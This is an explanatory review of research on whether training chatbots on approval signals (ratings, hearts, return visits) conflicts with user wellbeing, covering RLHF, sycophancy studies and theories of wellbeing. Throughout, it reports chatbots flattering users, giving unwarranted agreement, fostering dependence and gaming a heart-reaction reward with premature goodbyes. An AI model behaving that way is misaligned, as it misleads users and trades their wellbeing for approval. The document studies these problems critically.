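# Measuring Whether Helpfulness and User Wellbeing Trade Off in Chatbot Training

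## How chatbots are trained on approval, and what a trade-off would mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their makers train them further to give answers people find good, partly by using people's reactions, such as which of two answers someone picked, whether a user pressed thumbs-up, and whether the user came back the next day. But people can like things that aren't good for them, such as flattery or companionship that may take time away from better relationships. Researchers therefore ask whether training a chatbot to please its users makes their lives worse. When a study seems to show that it does, they also ask whether pleasing users really conflicts with their wellbeing or whether one of the two was measured badly.

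### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people's reactions central to training by pushing a model towards responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps that start from a base model, which can only continue a text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large base model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Engineers first train such a model on well-written questions and answers until it behaves like an assistant. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, the assistant writes many responses, the reward model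 scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring responses more often.

In a single comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. To turn thousands of such picks into a score, engineers usually borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score, *r*, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

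where *e* is about 2.718. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 points 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these chances match the raters' picks as closely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the response the rater chose. If the model had A ahead by 1 point and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction is larger.

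The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes no prediction. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical study that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. If three in four raters choose A over B, the fitted gap is about 1.1 points whether both responses would do the user good or both would do harm, because the raters could report only which one they liked better. The gap also doesn't measure how much is at stake. If 95% of raters slightly prefer the politer of two recipes, the gap is 2.9 points. If 60% prefer one of two pieces of advice about a marriage, it is 0.4, however important the choice is.

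Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for the quantity that matters. Training on a proxy can change a model a great deal, so engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A simpler way to use the same scores is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Either procedure can also amplify agreement with the user if the raters favored responses that agreed.

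RLHF is now only part of this later training. In mathematics and programming, companies increasingly base rewards on things a computer can check, such as whether the answer is correct. Lambert credits preference training mainly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A computer can't check whether someone should leave a job, so training for conversations like that has to rely on people's preferences or a company's written standards.

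### Other signals of approval

Approval is how much a user or rater likes a response or a chatbot at the time, and paid raters are only one source of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model while the rest keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. In April 2025, it added thumbs data as a training reward in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become more sycophantic, meaning that it gave more unwarranted agreement and praise.

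Return visits are another signal. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they would not return to something useless. The same post plays down time spent, since a short visit may mean that the user got what they came for. Some developers have pursued engagement much more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes chatbots built for entertainment and judged by conversation length and by how many users came back. Using a reward model to select responses raised retention by more than 30%.

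At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart), which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This check is weaker than it sounds because a return visit is itself a sign of approval, so the comparison relates one measure of approval to another.

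### Approval, helpfulness and wellbeing

Suppose a man is furious that his brother missed their father's birthday dinner. At midnight he pastes an angry message to his brother into a chatbot and asks whether to send it. One possible reply tells him that he has every right to be angry and should send it. He feels understood and taps thumbs-up, which is approval. Another reply points out that the message accuses his brother of never having cared about their father, asks whether he means it, and suggests waiting until morning. He may find this reply irritating, but it is probably more helpful. Helpfulness is how well a response serves the task or question the user brought, whether or not the user likes it. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes beyond the conversation, which here includes what happens between the brothers over the next year. Researchers try to measure wellbeing with questionnaires,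 or with later outcomes such as regret, loneliness or satisfaction with relationships.

Helpfulness, approval and wellbeing can diverge in any combination. If the man had asked for a more cutting message, a skilful rewrite would have been helpful and he would have liked it, but it might have ended his relationship with his brother. A reply that acknowledged the hurt and then raised the fourth sentence might have done well on all three. Sending the message may also be the right choice. If his brother has behaved like this for twenty years, it is accurate to tell the man that his anger is fair, and sending the message may do him a lot of good. Agreement is sycophantic only when the facts or the merits don't support it, so nobody can identify a harmful reply by its agreeableness alone.

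Companies distinguish helpfulness from approval and wellbeing in different ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". This separates helpfulness from approval, but they include attention to the user's wellbeing in it, along with immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards and autonomy. At Meta, Han and colleagues gave helpfulness its own reward model, separate from the one for hearts, and used the Bradley-Terry method to train it on expert annotators' comparisons of answers. A high helpfulness score there means that annotators preferred the answer, which is still a kind of approval, though more considered than a heart. A finding that "helpfulness" conflicts with wellbeing could concern any of these quantities.

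For much everyday work, the distinction between approval and wellbeing hardly matters. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for an opt-in chatbot mode that companies would train for long-term wellbeing, grant that preference training works well when people can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. They think the problems arise with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply once. But over several weeks of such replies, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation, and a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark any of them down.

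Repeated use can also lead to dependence, which is reliance that a user finds hard to give up or that displaces their own judgment or other people. Plenty of reliance is harmless. Askell and Carlsmith's test is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

A gap between approval and wellbeing need not come from commercial motives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could go wrong even if it cared only about its users' happiness. Their subject is media feeds, but the argument applies to anyone who infers what people want from what they do. A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be delighted when the host refills it or may be hoping the host will take it away, though a refill is probably safe if the bowl held salad.

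In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. An item appeals to the impulsive side with probability *p*, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective side gets value from the session until it has had enough, and another probability, *q*, governs how long that takes. The platform sees only the length of the session, so it can't tell whether a longer one means that *q* has risen and the user is getting more out of the visit, or that *p* has risen and the user is stuck there.

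### Three accounts of what is good for a user

Calling the midnight message bad for the man requires a view about what makes a life go well. The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted such views into three families in 1984. His classification has become standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises it and proposes a broader one. Each family allows a different kind of conflict between approval and wellbeing.

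Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. For them a thumbs-up is decent evidence of wellbeing, since it usually marks a pleasant moment. Approval can mislead only when pleasure now brings less pleasure or more pain later, as when the man enjoys his vindication for an evening and then misses his brother for a year. But suppose a chatbot tells a novelist every day that her mediocre manuscript is brilliant. If she never finds out and goes on enjoying the praise, a hedonist has no grounds for saying she is worse off. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine challenges that conclusion. The machine would give you the experience of writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against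 dismissing hedonism quickly because of that case, so whether the flattery harms the novelist remains disputed.

Desire theorists can say she is worse off because she wanted to write a good book and has not written one. How far wellbeing can conflict with approval on their view depends on which desires they count. If only present desires count, there is almost no conflict, because the user wanted agreement and got it. Economists moved toward desire theories for practical reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe, so they took choices to reveal preferences and satisfied preferences to constitute wellbeing. A company that treats return visits as proof of benefit reasons in much the same way. A standard counterexample to counting only present desires is an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to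 a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her, but he would be better off putting it down.

The desire theory of wellbeing still fails if we add up satisfied desires over a whole life. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and endless supply then satisfies. The addict gains one satisfied desire a day, so the theory counts the addiction as a benefit. It would also count a companion chatbot as benefiting its users if the chatbot created and satisfied a daily urge to return but did nothing else for anyone.

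Some desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed. On this view, approval and wellbeing conflict when a user likes a response they would have rejected had they known its consequences. Regret can be evidence of such a conflict, and so can a hindsight rating, which someone gives a response after learning its consequences or seeing them simulated. But hindsight supplies only part of the information a fully informed person would have. The Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Similarly, a user who has only known agreeable chatbots may report no regret because they have no conception of a different kind.

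Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This view leaves the most room for helpfulness and wellbeing to conflict. Someone could spend every evening with a chatbot instead of friends, enjoy it, know exactly what they were giving up, never regret it, and still be worse off. Critics find this view elitist. Hybrid theorists respond by counting friendship as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On their view, the person who prefers the chatbot may have lost nothing.

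Autonomy may also belong on the list, in which case overruling users for their own good harms their wellbeing in one respect. OpenAI has written that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. People will disagree about whether that is respectful or evasive. To address the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the chatbot's role and override its pushback, though they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

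The same users can thus show a conflict on one account of wellbeing and none on another. A mood questionnaire suits hedonism, while a question about regret comes closer to informed desire. Someone who holds an objective-list view might count evenings spent with friends. Studies that use these different measures can disagree without any of them being in error.

### What "trade-off" can mean

Even with an agreed measure of wellbeing, "trade-off" is ambiguous. Suppose a company has built three versions of a chatbot and scored each out of 100.

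| Model | Approval | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 40 |
| C | 68 | 55 |

Whether approval and wellbeing appear to trade off depends on which models are compared. Going from model A to model B raises approval by 10 points and lowers wellbeing by 10, so a team that had built only those two would conclude that each point of approval gained means a point of wellbeing lost. But model C scores 8 points higher than A on approval and 5 points higher on wellbeing, so replacing A with C is a Pareto improvement, a change that raises at least one of two goals and lowers neither. Moving from C to B does involve a trade-off, since it raises approval by 2 points but lowers wellbeing by 15. If nobody can build anything better, C and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable models on which one goal can rise only if the other falls. A is not on the frontier because C scores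 higher on both goals.

C would still beat A on any scale that kept the scores in the same order, but the exchange rate of 2 for 15 depends on the scale and is only as meaningful as the points themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, in which changing content in some directions raises engagement and makes users happier, while changing it in others raises engagement but makes them less happy.

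Han and colleagues report real numbers of this kind for approval and helpfulness, but they did not measure wellbeing. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, a light weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A heavier weight raised hearts by 28%, from about 1 per thousand messages to 1.28, and lowered helpfulness by 16%. This happened even though the team had found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated in general, so a positive correlation in ordinary responses does not rule out a trade-off when training pushes hard on one of the two.

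Han and colleagues write that such a trade-off "seems unavoidable given a constant optimization budget", and that they hope to push the Pareto frontier further. The qualification about the budget matters because testing three weights in one training recipe shows only what that recipe can do, and another recipe might produce a model like model C. The team suggests one candidate, which is to reward hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

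Someone who says that approval and wellbeing trade off could mean any of four things. The strongest claim is that the frontier slopes, meaning that even the best achievable models force a choice between the two, as B and C do. If one model were best on both, the frontier would be a single point and there would be no trade-off. Experiments can support the claim that the frontier slopes but not quite prove it, because someone may later build a model D that scores 72 and 58. Failed attempts to build D are evidence for the claim, and the evidence is stronger when the attempts were varied.

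A separate claim is that present models lie inside the frontier, as A does, and that the apparent conflict comes from shortcomings in how companies train them. One model like C is enough to prove this about A. The two claims can both be true, as they are in the invented example, so someone who points to A and C may not actually disagree with someone who points to C and B.

The approval measure may be wrong. Suppose B's 70 came from taps in the first minute, and a week later the same users would rate B at 60 and C still at 68. C would then lead on both approval and wellbeing, and the two would no longer conflict. Meta's use of heart reactions shows how an approval signal can mislead. Users often leave a heart on a message that closes a conversation, and after the heaviest training on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Some of the goodbyes came before the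 user had any reason to leave.

The harm measure can be wrong too. Perhaps researchers gave B its 40 by counting how often it agreed with people, assuming that agreement harms them, without checking how their lives went. They would have wrongly counted agreement with the man whose brother really had behaved badly for twenty years as harmful. If a proper follow-up put B's wellbeing score at 56, B would score highest on both approval and wellbeing, and the company would have no reason to hold it back. Bad measures can also hide a real conflict. A researcher who measures wellbeing by asking users how they feel as the chat ends is mostly measuring approval again, so the two scores will tend to match whatever happens to the users afterwards.

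## Three answers to whether the conflict is real

Researchers disagree about whether helpfulness and user wellbeing conflict in today's chatbots. Some think pleasing people and serving them conflict because of human nature, so no training method will fully reconcile the two. Others think people would approve of advice that serves them if they were asked after seeing how it turned out. A third group doubts that agreeable chatbots have done much harm. Few researchers hold any of these positions without qualification, and the same paper often contains arguments for more than one.

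### People want validation, and companies sell it

The case for a real conflict starts with most people's dislike of being contradicted. Someone who describes a fight with their partner would like to hear that they were right, and even a polite correction stings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and users still rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version. If people dislike contradiction itself, making the chatbot more polite will help only to a limited extent.

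Competition then gives companies a reason to supply what people like. A company that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree may lose users to a rival within weeks. Any benefit shows up much later, perhaps in someone's marriage, where the company can't see it or charge for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) concludes that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt chatbots and keep using them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that the same incentives could make sycophancy a permanent feature of companion chatbots. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on interviews and focus groups with people who use chatbots for emotional support, raises the concern that constant affirmation makes users feel better but sustains the problem they came with, so they keep coming back.

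A company might even change what its users want. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that a developer who profits from retention has a reason to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. After a year of praise from a chatbot, a writer who once wanted a frank editor might want only praise. Her approval would then be sincere and lasting, so a later survey would find no complaint.

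Competition can produce sycophancy even if users don't enjoy agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show this with an economic model. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how far a diet will lower her blood pressure, and she already has a guess. The company advertises the chatbot as very reliable, but it may be less reliable on her topic, and the company would like to hide that.

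If the user never checks the answers, the company can hide its chatbot's lower reliability better by exaggerating how far the answers differ from her guess than by agreeing with her. A reliable chatbot has good evidence, so its answers often land far from her guess, while a less reliable one that reports honestly has to rely more on her guess and stays closer to it. If the advertised chatbot would give its evidence 90% of the weight and the actual one gives it 50%, the actual one must stretch each departure from her guess by about a third to pass for the advertised one.

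The incentive can reverse if the user mostly checks answers that surprise her. A check tends to hurt the weaker chatbot because its answers are farther from the truth on average. If she checks surprising answers often enough relative to the others, the company does best by keeping some answers close to what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those.

Cheng and Reshidi assume this pattern of checking and do not test it on real users. Their result also concerns questions with a true answer, so it has little bearing on whether a man should send an angry message to his brother. Still, it means that a company could stop rewarding agreement and still have a motive to produce it. In their model, checking every answer equally often would not help, because the company would go back to exaggerating, and no other pattern of checking makes honest reporting the company's best policy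 either.

People don't always seem to want more agreement, which weakens the commercial argument. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that users slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic version, and that sycophancy had not risen across models since 2024. Naveed and Fain's deliberately sycophantic chatbots also earned no better ratings than the ordinary one. Companies therefore have little reason to keep making chatbots more flattering.

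But even if users want only a limited amount of agreement, that amount can still be bad for them. Someone who stops after four glasses of wine because they don't want a fifth may still wish they had stopped after one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that every model they examined gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they suggest that companies may already have settled near the level of agreement users like best. If that level is higher than the one that serves users best, the conflict is real even though it isn't getting worse.

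### Could more preference data remove the problem?

Quan Cheng (not the Cheng of the economic model) makes a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). He argues that sycophancy is built into learning from comparisons, and that "no amount of preference data can eliminate this problem".

He reasons from how a rater chooses the better of two answers. The choice depends on who is asking, why, and what they already know, as well as on accuracy, tone, length and much else. These factors affect one another, since the right amount of detail for a doctor would overwhelm a patient. The rater must reduce all of this to "A" or "B", which loses most of the judgment but preserves agreement with the user, because raters tend to see agreeable answers as good ones. A model trained on these choices therefore learns to agree, and more comparisons don't help because each one loses the same information.

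Cheng thinks prohibitions work differently. Anyone can check whether a response states a falsehood without knowing everything the user values. Adding a prohibition can only rule out responses, so after enough of them whatever remains should be acceptable. He recommends asking raters what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. He cites several methods that train models mainly by penalising bad answers and perform about as well as standard methods.

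Cheng's conclusion does not follow from the loss of information in each comparison. A chess result reduces hours of play to a win, a loss or a draw, yet rating systems rank players well after enough games. More data cannot correct a consistent bias, however. If raters choose a flattering answer over a better one 60% of the time, a million comparisons will only measure that 60% more precisely. Cheng may be right that more of the same data won't help, but the fault would lie in how raters judge under present conditions. If they learned how the advice had turned out before they chose, they might favor the better answer without any increase in the number of comparisons.

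Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how much the effect of training depends on that bias. Suppose a model endorses users' false beliefs 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. In their equations, training of moderate strength then raises the rate to about 40%. If corrections score one point higher instead, the same training lowers it to about 8%. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. Cheng's claim still holds to the extent that applying the penalty requires someone to identify which responses agree with the user, and a record of which answer won does not contain that information.

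*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) does not support the claim for which Cheng cites it, that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including two versions of Claude. One of these versions wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. They also found that the human preferences they analysed rewarded truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only agreement survives the compression.

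Prohibitions are also hard to apply to personal advice. To apply "Do not endorse an unfair accusation" to the man and his brother, someone has to work out whether the accusation is unfair, which takes the kind of contextual judgment that Cheng says a comparison loses. Ruling out bad responses also doesn't ensure that a good one remains, and a refusal such as "I can't help with that" breaks very few rules. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and he would keep preference training for them. Most relationship advice would therefore still depend on preference training.

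### Ratings come too early

On the second account, people want unwarranted agreement only in the moment and would judge it differently later. They give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the consequences of the advice may take months to appear. Anyone who trains a chatbot on immediate ratings will therefore see a conflict between approval and wellbeing that later ratings would shrink or remove.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its impulsive and reflective sides, shows how large the error can be. Here *p* is again the chance that the impulsive side takes over after an item, and *q* is the chance that the reflective side is still interested. Each item gives the reflective side an average value *v* while its interest lasts, and costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. For someone who opens the app at all, the expected number of items, *T*, and the expected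 net benefit, *S*, are

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the time after they have had enough, when their impulsive side keeps them there and they lose *W* with each further item for no benefit.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and the impulsive side never takes over. The user views five items on average and gains 2.5. If the company improves its content so that interest lasts longer, raising *q* to about 0.86, the session grows to seven items and the user gains 3.5. If it instead leaves *q* alone and makes the content more compulsive, raising *p* to two thirds, the session also grows to seven items, but the user gains only 0.5. If the company keeps raising *p* until the session reaches 7.5 items, the user gains nothing, and any further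 increase makes them quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who use an app heavily and then suddenly delete their account.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when users feel no compulsion. People may spend longer on an instructional series than on a single short video simply because the series takes longer to get to the point, and a chatbot that spread a two-line answer over five messages would prolong sessions in the same way. But if none of the available content is very compulsive and all of it has about the same value, maximising session length comes close to maximising benefit.

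Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out. A company can survey a small sample of users and check whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions lengthen. It can count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. It can also suggest a break, which gives people who were staying on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want to be there will carry on.

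Two assumptions limit what we can conclude about chatbots from the model. The first is that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual preferences, which is a philosophical choice that the data can't settle. The second is that the reflective side can predict how much good a visit will do. People who scroll for too long often know it, but the man who sends the midnight message may not know that the chatbot advised him badly, so even his reflective side would report satisfaction in a survey at the end of the session. To detect the mistake, someone has to ask him after he has seen the consequences.

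Anderson and colleagues explain why this is hard to turn into training. Suppose a woman discusses a failing relationship with a chatbot for six weeks, receives 300 replies, and says at the end that she wishes she had seen the truth sooner. It is unclear which replies training should discourage. A few may have misled her, or each may have been reasonable and only the pattern harmful. Her partner may also have hidden things so well that no reply would have helped. Engineers call dividing credit or blame for a late result among many earlier steps a credit-assignment problem. Immediate ratings and return visits provide a signal at almost every step, and the more plentiful signal tends to have more influence on training.

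They describe three remedies, each requiring more effort than the last. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to show that these features predict how people's lives go. The second is to train a model to forecast from part of a conversation how it will end, and use its forecasts as rewards along the way. The hardest is to collect real outcomes and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to estimate how much each reply contributed, but gathering the data takes months. Whichever method a company uses, someone has to decide which outcomes count.

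That decision involves three tensions, which Anderson and colleagues label When, Who and How. "When" is the choice between the user's reaction now and the result later. "Who" is the question of whose interests count. The brother never opened the chatbot, and a reply could serve the man well while treating his brother unfairly, so even a perfect hindsight rating from the man would leave out the effect on his brother. "How" concerns the chatbot's role, particularly whether it should carry out a request or question it. Today's training already settles all three by default, because it uses the current user's immediate reaction and produces chatbots that mostly comply.

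They want every provider to offer an opt-in mode in which the user picks a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The mode would also look for patterns over time, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and could slow the conversation down and ask whether the user wanted a different role. The provider would follow up days or weeks later if the user consented, and would rerun the same tests whenever it updated the model.

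Critics may say that such follow-ups are too intrusive and too noisy to train on. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on engagement, which may also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits it for that effect. This is a fair answer on privacy if the follow-ups stay voluntary and brief, but a weaker one on noise. If the later signal is too faint to learn from, developers will fall back on easily measured features of single replies, which could also be poor proxies.

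Perhaps the best evidence for this second account is that people seek out mentors, coaches and therapists, and trust them partly because they will say unwelcome things. But people usually hire a coach for a particular goal, often pay in advance and would find it awkward to walk out, whereas they can close a chatbot in a second. Anderson and colleagues also keep the current style of training as the default, partly to avoid annoying people who never asked for a coach. The users who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to switch the new mode on.

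### The charge of paternalism

A company that trains for wellbeing will sometimes put its own idea of a good life ahead of what the user asked for. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a person's stated preferences and what should happen if its assessment contradicts theirs. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. The problem arises in ordinary conversations. If a woman asks for help wording her resignation letter and the chatbot instead questions her about whether she has thought it through, she has a reasonable complaint.

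Anderson and colleagues would leave the choice of role and the final say with the user. They add that whenever the chatbot pushes back, it should give a brief reason based on the user's own goals or on the evidence. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar position by drawing on the role of fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who have a duty to act in a client's interest. A fiduciary advises the client but has no authority over the client's values. For example, a lawyer can advise a client against a lawsuit but still file it if the client insists.

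Defenders of wellbeing training can also point out that no chatbot is neutral, since training on instant ratings also steers people, towards whatever feels good in the moment. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because wellbeing training depends partly on the judgment of whoever wrote the questionnaire, while instant ratings at least reflect the user's own judgment, however hasty.

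The freedom to overrule also creates a problem. In the two-sided model, a user's reflective side might choose the coach on Sunday afternoon, and the impulsive side might switch it off at midnight on Tuesday. If the switch works instantly, the user loses the coach when they most need it. If the company imposes a delay, it overrules an adult's choice about a conversation. The user could choose the delay in advance, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. That leaves the decision with the user, though a choice made in one mood would then restrict them in another.

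All of this concerns what companies may do if approval and wellbeing conflict, not whether they conflict. What companies may do matters less if agreeable chatbots cause little harm.

### The harm is unproven or mismeasured

One reason to doubt the harm is that researchers identify sycophancy in different ways. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed considerably about which behaviors count, especially softened criticism and a comforting tone. Tests also produce conflicting results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on a test of social validation in advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on the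 subject, drew part of its definition from dictionaries because researchers had explored the concept so little.

A more basic worry is that none of these tests measures harm. They count how often the chatbot agrees with users, praises them or accepts their framing, even when the users are right, like the man whose brother really has behaved badly for twenty years.

Experiments on users come closer to measuring harm, but their results depend on the comparison. For example, half of all people might apologise after a quarrel if they spoke to no one, half after talking to a flattering chatbot, and 65% after talking to a critical one. A study that compared only the two chatbots would find a 15-point gap and might report that flattery discourages apologies, when flattery had no effect and criticism made apologies more common. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection against earlier work, which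 often lacked a group that used no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly guards against this problem by comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, and in two of its studies with a challenging one as well.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, and found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. Most of the experts they surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. Their explanation is that slanted advice can still be informative. If a friend calls everyone's writing "brilliant" and calls yours "good", you can tell that the friend likes yours less. Users who expect a chatbot to take their side can discount its support and still use the facts it gives. On this account, agreement misleads people mainly when a chatbot agrees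 more than they are used to, or when they don't know to expect it.

This is the best argument that a chatbot can be sycophantic without doing harm, but it may not extend to the conversations that worry people most. Participants chatted for about three minutes before doing tasks such as splitting a few dollars or estimating a tax bill. Discounting a chatbot's view of your marriage is probably harder, since the only account it has is yours, and you believe it. Even in the experiment, participants didn't fully discount the sycophancy, because a more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people together.

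Evidence about long-term use has a different weakness, because unhappy people may seek chatbots out. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. It suggests that heavy use may build a habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, or that people who are already struggling may be more likely to want a chatbot's company and to use it a lot. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that chatbots lower wellbeing.

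Surveying the same people over time gives better evidence, but it can't rule out other causes. If someone goes through a breakup between two surveys, they may start talking to a chatbot every night and also become less happy, without either change causing the other. The associations can also be small. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that, among people who kept using chatbots, heavier use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing at follow-up, with a coefficient of −0.11.

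A small average effect can hide serious harm. If wellbeing fell by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, everyone might be slightly worse off, or one person in ten might have lost a full standard deviation and the rest nothing. ChatGPT alone reached a billion weekly users by 2026, so a harm to one user in a thousand would affect a million people. Indirect measures can also miss harm. A mood questionnaire, for example, wouldn't detect the harm to a novelist whose chatbot calls her mediocre manuscript brilliant. The sceptics can fairly say that nobody has established the harm, but that doesn't show that agreeable chatbots are safe.

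### What each view predicts

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can address.

| Question | If the conflict is real | If ratings come too early | If the harm is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback reward harmful agreement? | Yes, even when raters are careful and informed | Yes for instant ratings, much less for hindsight ratings | It rewards agreement, most of it warranted or harmless |
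| Does the appeal last? | Yes, for weeks or longer | It fades, or turns to regret, once people see the results | It may well last, since little goes wrong |
| Does the chatbot cause the harm? | Yes, when researchers assign people to chatbots at random | Yes, when researchers assign people to chatbots at random | Little difference from using no chatbot |
| Can developers separate what users like from what hurts them? | Only in part, because people like the agreement itself | Largely, because people value warmth and useful help | There is little harm to remove |
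| Can training raise both approval and wellbeing? | At first, until the gains run out | Yes, if it uses later judgments | Approval can rise, but wellbeing will barely move |

To answer the question about feedback, researchers have to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement and collect both immediate and hindsight ratings of the same responses. If informed raters still prefer the flattering answer, collecting ratings later won't help much.

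Checking whether the appeal lasts is the clearest way to distinguish a real conflict from an effect of early ratings, but a lasting preference would be ambiguous. People who never discover that they received bad advice have no reason to change their minds, and people who tire of flattery may leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who had stopped conversing with a chatbot and kept it only for practical tasks because they felt it was manipulating them. A survey of the users who still chat would miss them. A convincing trial would track people who quit and find out how the advice turned out.

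Only a randomized trial that includes a group without a chatbot can show whether the chatbot causes harm. To separate what people like from what hurts them, researchers must vary warmth and agreement independently, for example by testing a chatbot that is kind but tells people they are wrong. If people like it as much as a kind chatbot that always agrees, the claim that they want agreement for its own sake is much weaker.

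Early gains in both approval and wellbeing would not settle the last question, since present models may resemble model A in the earlier example. But if developers kept training harder for approval and users' lives kept getting better, people who believe in the conflict would have to reconsider.

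## Whether preference data reward harmful agreement

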